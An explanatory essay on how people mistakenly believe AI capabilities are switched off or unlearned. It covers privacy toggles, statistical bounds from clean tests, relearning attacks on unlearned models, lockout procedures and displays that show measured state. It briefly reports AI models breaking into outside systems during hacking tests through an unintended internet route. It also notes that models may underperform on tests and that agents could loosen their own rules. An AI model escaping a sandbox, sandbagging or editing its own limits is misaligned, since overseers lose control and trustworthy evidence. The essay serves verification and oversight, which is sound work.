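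Deleted conversations disappear from view too. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 chatbot users in the UK. Almost all expected the company to permanently delete their data within a few days after they deleted a chat history or an account. Almost half also expected that the model would, within those few days, lose what it had learned from the data.

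*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed companies' policies in autumn 2025. Google kept conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even when the user deleted them. Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its safety classifiers had flagged them. An empty chat list therefore didn't show that a company had deleted every conversation. The paper argues for stronger privacy protection, but both exceptions come from the companies' own documents. The policies may have changed since the review.

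### The toggle reads "off"

Even when a system fully enforces a toggle, people may misunderstand what "off" covers.

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine kinds of privacy and security control. They recruited 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant was shown four of the nine controls and, for each one, imagined a chatbot that had it. They rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be.

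| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) |
| Delete account and data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Memory toggle | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Training opt-out | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Processing on the user's device only | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

*Odds ratios from Kwesi and colleagues. A value of 0.40 means that the odds of a higher rating were 40 per cent of those for deleting a conversation. The values for deleting an account, and the memory toggle's value for helpfulness, don't differ significantly from the baseline.*

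Participants felt much less protected by the memory toggle and the training opt-out than by deletion, partly because of confusion. Some didn't know whether "training" meant training their own chatbot or everyone's. On-device processing confused 33 people. One thought it let them continue a conversation on another device, and another thought it determined whether the AI used "cloud-based knowledge". Someone with the second belief might choose on-device processing and wrongly conclude that the assistant could no longer use outside information, when the setting only changes where the computation happens.

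The low ratings reflect dislike as well as misunderstanding. Some people understood the training opt-out well but disliked learning from it that the company would otherwise train on their conversations. A third of the participants (34.2 per cent) doubted that such controls would work as promised. That doubt offers some protection, because people who distrust a toggle are less likely to rely on it. A similar share (32.8 per cent) said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, would let them be more honest with the chatbot. If a control failed, these people would have revealed more because they had relied on it. Kwesi and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two or more comprehension checks, so the study probably understates how many people misread these controls.

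Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock-up of a setting for opting out of model training and asked for its most likely effect. Just over half (54 per cent) correctly said that the company would stop using their data for future training but that the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36 per cent thought that the model would lose that too, and 10 per cent thought that training on their data would continue. The setting doesn't attempt the removal that the 36 per cent expected, which would require the company to retrain the model or make it unlearn each person's data. Only 15 of the 211 participants had ever opted out, so most were judging a setting they had never used.

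Exceptions can also apply while the toggle stays off. Under the policies that Mireshghallah and Li reviewed, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on a conversation if the user rated a reply with a thumbs up or down, even if the user had opted out of training. ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" still kept conversations for up to 30 days. In July 2025, Google gave Gemini access to data from the phone, messages and WhatsApp apps whether the Gemini Apps Activity setting was on or off. The setting's name refers to a record of the user's activity, but someone who had turned it off could easily think they had restricted what Gemini could access.

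People act on what they think memory and training settings do. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students complete office-style tasks in an imitation of ChatGPT. In the first session, none of them used either setting. In the second, a panel highlighted personal details in their messages and offered shortcuts to both settings. One student opted out of training, disabled memory, and then stopped anonymising personal details, explaining that the company had promised not to train on the content. But the opt-out restricts only what the company may do with the text after receiving it, so the student was still sending the company those details.

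Only two of the ten students disabled memory, and neither was sure what would happen. The student who had stopped anonymising didn't expect the imitation chatbot to forget earlier messages in the same conversation, but it did. The student noticed because the chatbot stopped working as usual. If the toggle had removed less than the student expected, nothing in the conversation would have changed.

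### Why people stop checking

People check an automatic system less when it behaves consistently, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this with a flight simulation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to notice.

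The system caught a constant share of faults for one group and alternated between catching many and catching few for the other. Participants noticed about 33 per cent of the faults it missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82 per cent when it varied. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges detected the failures well in both conditions. The poor performance therefore came from the combination of a steady system and other work to do, and administrators typically work under similar conditions.

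The experiment tested people watching gauges, so the percentages don't carry over to people managing AI settings. An operator with a toggle may well be worse off. The participants knew that faults could occur and had gauges that showed them, whereas a settings page that still displays "off" gives no sign of a fault.

The same tendency may appear in the study by Nezhad and colleagues. Their panel recognised names, addresses and social security numbers but not other sensitive details, such as bank account numbers, and a note warned that it might miss some. Four students noticed such details or realised that there might be some, yet did nothing to protect them. Only one student looked for what the panel had missed. Ten people are too few to establish a rate, and the students may have cared less about those details.

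### What people believed and what the system did

A study has to record what a person believes and also check the system to show that the person wrongly believes a capability was removed. Few studies do both. Kwesi and colleagues asked about imaginary chatbots, so there was no system to check. Malki and colleagues compared beliefs with what companies say their settings do, so they would miss any setting that doesn't work as described.

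*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could stop a language model from inferring personal facts from text. The researchers gave 240 Americans short texts from which a model could infer a fact such as the writer's age or occupation. They told participants which fact it was and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. When the researchers ran the inference again, only 28 per cent of the rewrites had worked. Paraphrasing was the most popular method and the least effective, while more general or ambiguous wording did better. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought they had succeeded, so the 72 per cent failure rate doesn't show how often people wrongly believed they had.

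Most participants in these studies were consumers or students. Professionals know their systems better, but they also manage more settings and may be responsible for thousands of users. The closest evidence on professionals is Sarter and Woods's simulator study of pilots and, for developers, the accidental evidence of the error in Yan's reference table. No published study seems to have asked administrators which AI functions they believe are off and then tested whether those functions still work.

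## Testing whether a capability is absent

An operator who doesn't want to rely on a refusal or a toggle can test the running system, but only against a definite claim. "The model has unlearned X" is too vague because it doesn't specify which copy of the model it refers to, whether the model had a search tool, or how hard anyone tried to get X out of it.

### The claim to test

A claim of absence becomes testable when it names the capability, the version of the system, the routes the tester covered, the effort spent on elicitation, and the date. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best performance a model is capable of, for example by rewording a question or allowing several tries. With invented figures, "the model has unlearned X" might become:

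> On 2 November 2026, version 3.1 of the model, compressed to four bits and running without tools, correctly answered 27 per cent of 400 four-option questions about X. The testers tried five wordings of each question. They then trained a copy for 500 steps on other facts about X, and it scored 30 per cent. After the same training, the original model scored 64 per cent, and a model with no X in its training data scored 29 per cent.

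A detailed account of the tests is less impressive than a short one, but the details prevent mistakes. A colleague who wants to connect the model to a search engine can see that nobody tested it with one. A customer who wants to fine-tune it for 5,000 steps can see that the testers stopped at 500.

The law firm's claim about web access needs the same parts. The firm might write that on 2 November, in the desktop app, the assistant failed to open a test page with either the search tool or the tool for running programs. Anyone who knows that the firm also uses the mobile app will notice that the claim doesn't cover it.

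A claim based on finding no cases should also give an upper limit on their rate, instead of only reporting zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports a check for false positives that found none in 20 components. The paper gives an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the error rate, below the 20 per cent tolerance fixed in advance, and adds that the limit doesn't cover kinds of component outside the sample. Fixing the tolerance in advance matters because it is tempting, once the result is known, to accept whatever limit the test reached.

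### What a run of failures can establish

Suppose a tester asks for a capability n times and never gets it. If the system shows it with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of attempts without a success needed for tighter bounds: 29 for a rate below 10 per cent, 299 for below 1 per cent, and 2,995 for below 0.1 per cent.

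Even at a rate of one per cent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and an assistant that received 10,000 such requests a day would comply with about 100 of them.

Common test collections are too small to rule out low rates of harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. With the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, a tester would see no harmful answers 73.1 per cent of the time. The largest of the eight collections in the paper has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If the model gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, seven of the eight would be large enough. A clean result can still be worth reporting, since no harmful answers to 520 prompts shows with 95 per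 cent confidence that the rate is below 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than one attempt if the model refuses them all for the same reason. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* also divides its data into 54 finer cases, again with no errors. Using those cases would lower the limit from 13.9 to 5.4 per cent, but the paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components, presumably because cases from the same component aren't independent.

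The bound also covers only the routes the tester tried, and sets no limit on how often an untested route works. If three routes each work at most 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is at most 3 per cent. *R-BED* notes that adding the rates is safe however much the routes overlap. To be 95 per cent confident of all three limits at once, a tester needs 408 failures on each route instead of 299.

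Some failures may be of a kind nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to put an upper bound on the chance of meeting one. The number of kinds of failure seen exactly once helps to estimate this chance. If 3,000 sessions include 30 such kinds, a standard estimate is that 30 ÷ 3,000, or 1 per cent, of future sessions will contain a new kind. The paper tests several bounds on samples from 4,961 recorded sessions, for which it can calculate the true figure. Such estimates depend on the test sessions resembling later use, so they can't account for a route that nobody took in any session.

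### How much a clean result should reassure

The upper bound is on how often a system shows a capability. An operator usually wants to know the probability that the capability remains, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

Suppose operators try to remove a capability from 1,000 systems, but it remains in 200. A test that detects the capability in 60 per cent of the systems that have it, and never gives a false alarm, will catch 120 of the 200. It will pass the other 80, along with the 800 systems that lack the capability. So 80 of the 880 systems that pass, or 9.1 per cent, still have it. If the test's detection rate were 95 per cent, only 10 of the 810 systems that pass, or 1.2 per cent, would still have it.

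This is Bayes' rule. With a prior probability π that the capability remains and a detection rate s, it gives

P(capability remains, given a clean result) = π(1 − s) ÷ [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

The assumption about false alarms has little effect on how far a clean result can be trusted. If the weaker test wrongly flagged a tenth of the 800 good systems, the figure would rise only from 9.1 to 10 per cent. False alarms would matter much more to an operator whose system the test had flagged.

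The conclusion depends heavily on the prior probability that the capability remains. Twenty per cent might suit a firewall rule that an experienced engineer has just written, but it looks too low for unlearning, given how often further training has brought the knowledge back. If the prior is 90 per cent and a test that detects the knowledge 60 per cent of the time finds nothing, there is still a 78 per cent chance that the knowledge remains. Even with a test that detects it 95 per cent of the time, the chance is 31 per cent.

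A second test may help less than expected. If two tests each detect the capability 60 per cent of the time and miss it for unrelated reasons, two clean results reduce the 9.1 per cent to 3.8. But if neither tries the mobile app, both will miss the same systems and the figure stays at 9.1. *R-BED* gives a general limit for two safeguards that also applies to two tests: the chance that both fail can be as high as the smaller of their failure rates. It recommends planning for that worst case unless someone has shown that the two fail independently. Running a different kind of test is therefore usually a better use of time than repeating the first one.

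Testers can estimate the detection rate with positive controls, which are cases where they know the capability is present. If a test finds it in 12 of 20 such cases, 60 per cent is a reasonable estimate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at least 95 per cent, a tester needs at least 59 controls, even if the test finds the capability in every one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With five controls, a tester can show that the test is able to detect the capability, but not that it rarely misses it.

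### Choosing a test for the place of removal

A good test of one kind of removal can be nearly useless for another. Six of the 141,006 hacking-test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. Suppose someone had tried to discover the open internet connection by waiting for one. If the runs were independent, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one would have taken

ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/23,500) ≈ 70,000 runs

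A single outbound connection attempt from a test machine could have revealed the open route in seconds.

The figure of 70,000 is only a rough illustration, because four of the six runs involved the same scenario and the same organisation. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents and raises the number of runs needed to about 141,000, as many as Anthropic reviewed. A tester who kept repeating a scenario that gave the model no reason to look outside might never have seen a break-in. The six also include only runs with intrusions, not every run that used the internet. A tester who watched for any outside traffic would have needed fewer runs, but Anthropic doesn't give the figure needed to calculate how many.

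The connection attempt is much more efficient because it doesn't depend on how a model behaves. A network rule lets a request through or blocks it, and usually treats identical requests the same way. If the attempt succeeds, the route is open, but a failure covers only one path to one destination, so the tester has to repeat the attempt for each of the others.

| Where the operator tried to remove the capability | Suitable test | Positive control | What can still be open after a failed attempt |
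|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Try to reach a harmless outside server from the machine itself | The same attempt from a connected machine | Other network paths and destinations |
| Tool permission | Send a harmless call to the tool and see whether it runs | The same call with permission | Other tools that can do the same thing |
| Product setting | Make the same harmless request in every app the setting should cover | The same request with the function on | Apps, accounts and data outside the test |
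| Written instruction or trained refusal | Make many varied requests | The same requests to a version without the instruction or training | Requests unlike the ones in the test |
| Model weights | Ask questions in several formats, before and after further training | The original model | Knowledge that more or different training would bring back |

An administrator who asks the assistant to use a tool may not learn whether the tool is blocked. If the model declines, it never sends a call, so the permission check never runs. To test the permission, the administrator has to send the call directly, or have the vendor send it if they lack the access.

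The positive control matters just as much for settings. If a request fails while web access is off, the setting may have worked or the test page may have been down. *R-BED* recommends running identical tests with and without the restriction, then comparing the lower bound on the success rate without it to the upper bound with it. If a request succeeds in all 50 attempts without the restriction and in none of 50 with it, those bounds are 94.2 per cent and 5.8 per cent, so the restriction has cut the rate by about 94 per cent or more. If the request had failed every time in both conditions, the restriction might be having no effect.

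### Eliciting knowledge from the weights

Testers can check for network access by trying to connect, but they have no equivalent test for a model's knowledge. A low score may mean only that they didn't try hard enough to draw the knowledge out.

Prompting is the kind of elicitation that takes less work. The tester varies the wording, language or answer format and allows several tries. Deeb and Roger say that plain questions measure only how often unlearned information comes out in ordinary use. Prompts that try harder to draw the information out are a better test of whether it remains, but nobody can try them all. They cite a model unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles activations. Many automated attempts failed to bring out the model's knowledge, but some prompts that people wrote by hand succeeded. Testers have also trained small classifiers, called linear probes, to read the knowledge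 from a model's activations. Probes scored poorly on RMU models that still revealed the knowledge when prompted, so a low probe score isn't good evidence of removal either.

Further training is a stronger form of elicitation than prompting, because it can undo a change that none of the tested prompts get around. Feng and colleagues treat its success rate as an upper limit on what the other methods can find. They cite an experiment in which an RMU model's score on biology questions rose from 29.9 per cent to 62.4 per cent after training on five examples. The original model scored 64.4 per cent.

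How much testing is enough depends on who will have access to the model. People who can download the weights can also train them, so a developer who plans to publish the weights needs the further-training test. For a model that customers can reach only through a chat window, thorough prompting may be enough, as long as the company doesn't later fine-tune or compress it. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which weakens any conclusion drawn from a low score.

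### The original model and the untrained one

Scores from an unlearned model mean little without scores from two other models. The original model is the positive control. A model that never had the material in its training data indicates how much can be learned from the test itself. The table uses the invented figures from the claim about X and adds some for a second unlearned version.

| Model | Score before further training | Score after further training |
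|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 64% |
| Never trained on X | 26% | 29% |
| Unlearned, version 3.1 | 27% | 30% |
| Unlearned, version 3.2 | 27% | 58% |

*Invented scores on 400 four-option questions about X.*

Before further training, the two unlearned versions look the same. Afterwards, version 3.2 scores far above the model that never had X, so its knowledge must have survived. If the model that never had X had also reached 58 per cent, it would be more likely that the training had taught all the models something about the questions. If the original had dropped to 30 per cent, the training would have damaged the models, and version 3.1's low score would not be evidence of removal.

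The share of the knowledge that survives can be estimated from the scores after training:

Surviving share = (unlearned − never trained) ÷ (original − never trained)

This gives 29 ÷ 35, or 83 per cent, for version 3.2 and 1 ÷ 35, or 3 per cent, for version 3.1. Unlike Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, this measure corrects for guessing. But with only 400 questions, the difference between two scores near 30 per cent is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The surviving share for version 3.1 could therefore be as high as a fifth, and a careful developer would say so or use more questions.

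Researchers can get a comparison model that never learned X without the expense of training a large one from scratch. They can test invented facts, such as the birthdays Deeb and Roger made up, or use a model that predates the questions, as Feng and colleagues did. A developer could also train a small model without X, but it might learn less from the further training than a large one would, which would lead researchers to attribute too much of the large model's improvement to surviving knowledge.

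### Checking an unlearning claim from outside

An auditor who receives only the finished model may not know which data format to use for retraining. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models tended to relearn from fewer examples when those examples had the same format as the unlearning data. An auditor who retrains on textbook passages when the developer used multiple-choice questions may stop too early and wrongly report that the capability is absent. Developers who claim to have removed a capability therefore need to disclose the unlearning method and the format of the data they used. Deeb and Roger guard against weak retraining by trying several learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and keeping the one that recovers the most knowledge.

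Feng and colleagues, who earlier objected that tests can teach the answers, propose that testers state how much information a test could add to the model and keep that amount within a fixed limit. They admit that their ways of measuring this are rough, so testers can enforce the limit only roughly.

They also want results for several answer formats, and one of their experiments strongly supports this. They compared the original Zephyr 7B with two unlearned versions, one made with RMU and the other with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to avoid its old answers. For 100 questions on each of three hazardous subjects, they searched for the shortest added text that led each model to the right answer, and counted a success if that text was short enough.

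When the models only had to rank the right letter above the other three, both unlearned versions, RMU and NPO, did almost as well as the original. When they had to rank it above every other token in the vocabulary, both did much worse. When the models had to write out the answer, the RMU version did worse than the original on biology and cybersecurity, while the NPO version tended to do better. A developer could describe NPO as a success or a failure by choosing the format, so a claim that reports results from only one format deserves suspicion.

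Another proposed test checks whether the model has memorised particular texts. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce a much longer passage, the model almost certainly has that passage stored, and the unlearning has failed. If no short prompt does this, the model may still have stored the facts without the wording.

Nearly all of these tests can disprove a claim of removal more firmly than they can support one. Deeb and Roger conclude that information remains if accuracy is high after retraining, but only that it is probably gone if accuracy is near chance. Some unlearning methods are designed to slow later training, so a model can pass a short relearning test while still retaining the knowledge. Feng and colleagues tested only a few methods, on academic benchmarks. For now, an auditor can honestly certify that a stated amount of effort failed to restore the knowledge.

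### How mechanics check that a machine is off

American employers have to cut a machine off from its energy sources before a mechanic reaches into it, because the mechanic could lose an arm if somebody else started it. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), a federal workplace safety rule from 1989 numbered 1910.147, prescribes the order of steps. Workers shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy sources, attach locks or warning tags, and release any stored energy, such as pressure in a pipe. They then verify that the isolation has worked before starting the job.

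OSHA's lockout/tagout rule accepts a device as isolation only if it physically stops energy, as a disconnect switch or a valve does. Push buttons and selector switches don't qualify because they only send a command. A toggle in an AI control panel resembles the push button, and a network block is closer to the disconnect switch. A "Do Not Operate" tag is much like an instruction in a system prompt, and OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

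The verification is simple. In OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, the worker makes sure that nobody is exposed, presses the normal start button, and checks that the machine doesn't run. The worker then returns the control to "off" so that the machine won't start when the power comes back. Similarly, an administrator can have the assistant try to open a harmless test page, check that the attempt fails, and then delete any account or permission created for the test.

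In electrical work, a wire can be live in a machine that won't run, so pressing the start button isn't enough. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022) also requires a qualified person to test the parts with an instrument and to look for power reaching the circuit from an unrelated source. If the circuit carries more than 600 volts, that person must check the instrument immediately before and immediately after the test. These checks serve as a positive control, because a broken meter gives the same reading as a dead wire. The second check catches a meter that failed after the first. Someone testing whether web access is off can likewise open the test page from a connected account before and after the attempt that should fail.

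The same regulation requires workers to treat disconnected parts as live until someone has locked or tagged them. For an AI system, this would mean assuming that a capability is on until somebody has tested it. OSHA's lockout rule also requires an employer and an outside contractor to tell each other about their lockout procedures before the work starts. This requirement is relevant to the hacking tests, in which Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about internet access.

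The comparison with machine lockout works better for networks, tools and settings than for knowledge. Pressing the start button once usually shows whether a machine will run, but a model that refuses 99 requests may comply with the next. A machine's energy sources also tend to stay where they are. Even so, OSHA requires a written procedure unless the machine meets several conditions, including having a single, easily identified energy source and no dangerous stored energy. Few AI agents would meet the equivalent conditions.

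### When to test again

Any clean result depends on conditions that can change. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines statistical certificates that limit the chance of an AI agent completing a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. It warns that audits don't test the assumptions behind such certificates, and that the certified number can change substantially if the assumptions do. The parts of an absence claim, the lockout rule and the failures described earlier suggest these occasions for a retest:

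- The weights have changed. This includes fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose, compression, and a vendor's replacement of the model behind an unchanged product name.
- The system has a new route, such as another tool, data source, app or network connection.
- Someone has altered the code that enforces the restriction, or moved a function it relies on. Knight Capital did this in 2005 without retesting Power Peg.
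- The vendor has redefined what a setting covers, as Microsoft did with Researcher and Analyst.
- Somebody has switched the capability back on for a test or a repair. When workers have to re-energise a machine in the middle of a job, OSHA requires them to go through the isolation steps again, and these include the verification.
- The system has new users or a new purpose that makes the old tolerance too generous. A limit of 1 per cent may suit a homework helper but not a system that handles client secrets.
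- Researchers have found a better way to elicit the capability. The system is the same as before, but the effort in the old claim is no longer the best available.
- Responsibility has passed to another person, team or contractor, who may know the setting but not its exceptions. OSHA requires specific procedures for keeping the protection in place when shifts or personnel change.
- There is a sign that the capability still works, or a similar failure has come to light elsewhere. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure.

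Most of these changes require repeating only part of the original testing. Adding a tool requires a connection attempt from that tool, but not another relearning test, because the weights haven't changed. New weights require repeating the knowledge tests and checking the refusals with fresh requests, but a firewall rule will work as before and doesn't need retesting.

Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge, so retesting needs a schedule as well as a list of triggers. If stored energy could build up again during a job, OSHA requires workers to keep verifying that the machine is isolated until the job is done or the danger has passed. A vendor's unannounced update could similarly restore a capability, and a simple check such as the connection attempt can run automatically every day. OSHA also requires an authorised employee other than those using a lockout procedure to inspect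 it at least once a year, with a record of the machine, the date and the people involved. An annual review by someone who didn't write the claim that the capability is absent would be a reasonable minimum for AI systems too, though no study has measured how many false beliefs it would catch.

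## Displays that show what is really switched off

A test corrects a mistaken belief only if the person who holds the belief sees the result. An administrator who opens a settings page usually sees the requested setting and nothing about whether anyone has checked it. The errors described so far suggest five rules for a better display:

- Show the measured state beside the commanded one. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command.
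- State the scope, including what the setting leaves out. "No users" didn't stop people from sharing Copilot agents with individual colleagues.
- Give the time and method of the last check. The staff at Moerdijk relied on tests of a catalyst that had since changed.
- Show "unknown" when there is no valid check. Otherwise people will take the setting for the answer.
- Announce any change that the operator didn't make, and keep the announcement up until someone acknowledges it. Microsoft's notice about Researcher and Analyst expired after three months, but the exception remained.

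Some research systems already connect the display to the software that enforces permissions. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes software that intercepts each call an agent makes and allows it only if the user has granted a matching permission. The dashboard manages the same permissions that the software checks. But the software guarantees only that it applies those permissions. An agent that may read this week's calendar could still work out next week's meetings from an event marked "weekly". The dashboard would correctly show no permission for next week, and an administrator could wrongly conclude that the agent knows nothing about that week's meetings.

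### The row "Internet access: off", redesigned

Suppose a team runs hacking tests on twelve machines that should have no internet connection, and its control panel reads "Internet access: off". A row that follows the five rules might read:

> Internet access
> Requested: off, by the evaluation team, 2 November, 09:00
> Measured: no connection found in 36 attempts, 2 November, 14:05
> Tested: web requests, name lookups and the package registry, from all 12 machines
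> Not tested: the file server that the machines share
> Changes by others since 09:00: none
> Next check: 14:20

Every 15 minutes, a small program on each machine tries to reach a harmless outside server by each of the three routes. A thirteenth machine, which does have a connection, makes the same attempts as a positive control.

| Display | Condition | What the test software does |
|---|---|---|
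| Off, confirmed | The team requested "off", every attempt from the test machines failed, and the attempts from the connected machine succeeded | Lets tests start |
| Connected, should be off | The team requested "off", but at least one attempt got through | Pauses all tests and names the machine and the route |
| Unknown | No check has finished since the last change, or two checks in a row did not finish | Starts no new tests and gives the reason |
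| On, confirmed | The team requested "on", and the attempts got through | Lets tests start if they are supposed to have a connection |
| No connection, should be on | The team requested "on", but an attempt failed while the connected machine's succeeded | Tells the team |

When someone clicks "off", the row changes to "unknown" and stays there until the first check finishes. It goes back to "unknown" whenever an engineer changes the network, adds a machine or installs new software, because the last check tested the system as it was before the change.

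The display shows "connected, should be off" after a single successful attempt to reach the capability. Later failures don't clear this status, since a faulty route may work intermittently. It clears only after someone records the cause and a full check then finds nothing.

The word "failed" is ambiguous in such a panel. It could mean that a connection attempt failed, which is the desired result, or that the check didn't run, and a tired engineer could mistake one for the other. The row can instead show "no connection found" for the first and "check did not finish" for the second. If the connected machine can't reach the outside server either, the check also counts as unfinished, because the server may be down.

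After one unfinished check, the row keeps the last result, shows its age and adds a note. After a second, it changes to "unknown". If a route opens at a random moment, the panel is wrong for seven and a half minutes on average and 15 at most. If the checks have stopped too, it can be wrong for up to 30 minutes. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted much longer, at least ten hours.

The panel should also control how tests run. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) argues that a permission interface is useful only when it changes what the agent executes. Here the test software does not start a test while the row reads "unknown". It could also use the measured state to write the sentence about internet access in the model's prompt, so that the model is not told it has no connection just because access is switched off in the settings.

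A row like this would probably have shown the open connection in Anthropic's tests before the first run, if the check had covered an open route. If Anthropic and Irregular had both seen the "Requested" line, they might also have noticed that they understood the setup differently.

### Labels for written rules

Nothing shows developers whether the security rules they write in a CLAUDE.md file are enforced, so Yan wants the unenforced ones marked. An editor could mark each rule as the developer writes it. The rules below come from Yan's examples.

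| Rule | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not run rails credentials" | Enforced | A deny rule can block this exact command |
| "Never merge to main, only the user does that" | Partly enforced | A control can stop every merge or ask each time, but can't express the exception |
| "Never log passwords, tokens, IBAN, or customer location" | Left to the model | No built-in control reads what goes into a log |

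The first mark should appear only when the deny rule is active in the developer's own settings. Yan also suggests that the software log each time a rule would have applied, and help developers turn their sentences into checks they can review.

Letting a language model assign the marks would be risky. Most of the matches that Yan's classifier reported failed the strict standard, so an editor built on it would wrongly mark many rules as enforced and create the false belief it is meant to prevent. The editor should base each mark on the settings and use the weaker mark in doubtful cases.

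*TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent, already sorts rules in a similar way. A program checks rules when it can compute whether the agent has complied, and a language model checks rules that need interpretation. A clear rule without a reliable check stays as guidance, and an ambiguous one becomes inactive, meaning the agent never sees it. An editor should display inactive rules prominently, because their author will assume the agent has at least read them.

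The marks also need to show when a check happens. In one *TellOnce* example, the user wants the agent to keep certain comments in the code, and the system can ask for a revision only after the agent has written the file. A check at that point is good enough for comments, but it would be too late for a rule against deleting a database.

A display should also use different symbols for a check by another model and a fixed block, because the model can miss things. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems, then examined five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer such AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and users couldn't always control the guardrails.

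*ContextCov* (2026) turns instruction files into executable checks and blocks ambiguous cases, so it may block a command everywhere when the developer meant to block it in one folder. The paper openly accepts this drawback of strict enforcement and treats it as useful feedback, with good reason. People notice a block that is too broad because it stops their work, whereas one that is too narrow goes unnoticed. *ContextCov* also lets the agent propose a correction to the rule. A person should approve any correction that loosens the rule, or the agent will end up editing its own limits.

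*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) applies the same kind of label to a whole system, marking each guarantee about the software around a model as tested, believed or open. "Tested" means that a test existed and passed when Joshi recorded the evidence. "Believed" means that the guarantee rests on reasoning, a single observation or partial tests. "Open" means that the guarantee is unresolved, or known to be false and not yet fixed. Of the 83 guarantees, 56 are tested, 12 believed and 15 open.

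Joshi's rule for changing a label would suit a control panel. A new run can lower a label but never raise it, and only a test in the permanent collection can change a guarantee's label to "tested". Joshi built the software and assigned the labels from notes on earlier tests, so they have had no outside check. A panel that used this rule would need to add a date to each label.

### Whether people notice an indicator

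A correct display doesn't help people who don't look at it. The best data on this come from laptop cameras, which have a small light that comes on during recording. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues told 98 people that the study was about how people do tasks on a computer. The camera came on for ten seconds while each person read, wrote, played a game or watched a video, and again while they filled in a paper questionnaire in front of the laptop.

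Afterwards, 28 per cent mentioned the light or the camera when asked whether anything unexpected had happened during the computer task. When shown a list of possible events, 45 per cent picked the light. The recordings support the higher figure, since 49 per cent of the people with usable videos had looked at the camera. When asked about the paper task, no one mentioned the light unprompted, and 5 per cent picked it from the list.

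In a second experiment with 81 people, some saw only the light. For the others, a large red camera symbol also flashed across the screen and then shrank into a corner, where it kept blinking.

| Answer when prompted | Light only (37 people) | Light and symbol (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the indicator, computer task | 41% | 93% |
| Noticed the indicator, paper task | 5% | 59% |
| Said the camera was recording, computer task | 38% | 25% |
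| Said the camera was recording, paper task | 5% | 18% |

*Results from the second experiment by Portnoff and colleagues.*

The symbol made people far more likely to notice that something had happened, but no more likely to know what it was. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. One participant remembered "a few red arrows or shapes". This suggests that when an AI panel signals a change nobody requested, the signal needs to be large and include words, such as "This machine can now reach the internet".

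This experiment doesn't show which feature of the symbol helped, because the symbol differed from the light in size, colour and movement. Each person also saw the symbol at most twice, and people who saw it every day might learn to ignore it.

### What the indicator is connected to

An indicator can also be easy to see and wrong. Brocker and Checkoway (2014) demonstrated in *iSeeYou* that the camera on some older Apple computers could record while its light stayed dark. Apple had intended to make this electrically impossible. According to AppleInsider's *Researchers find way to activate iSight cameras without alerting users*, the light was connected to the sensor's standby signal and came on when the sensor left standby. The light therefore showed a signal that normally accompanied recording, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed a signal that normally matched the valve's position.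 Recording with the light off would be harder if the light depended on the power the sensor needs to work.

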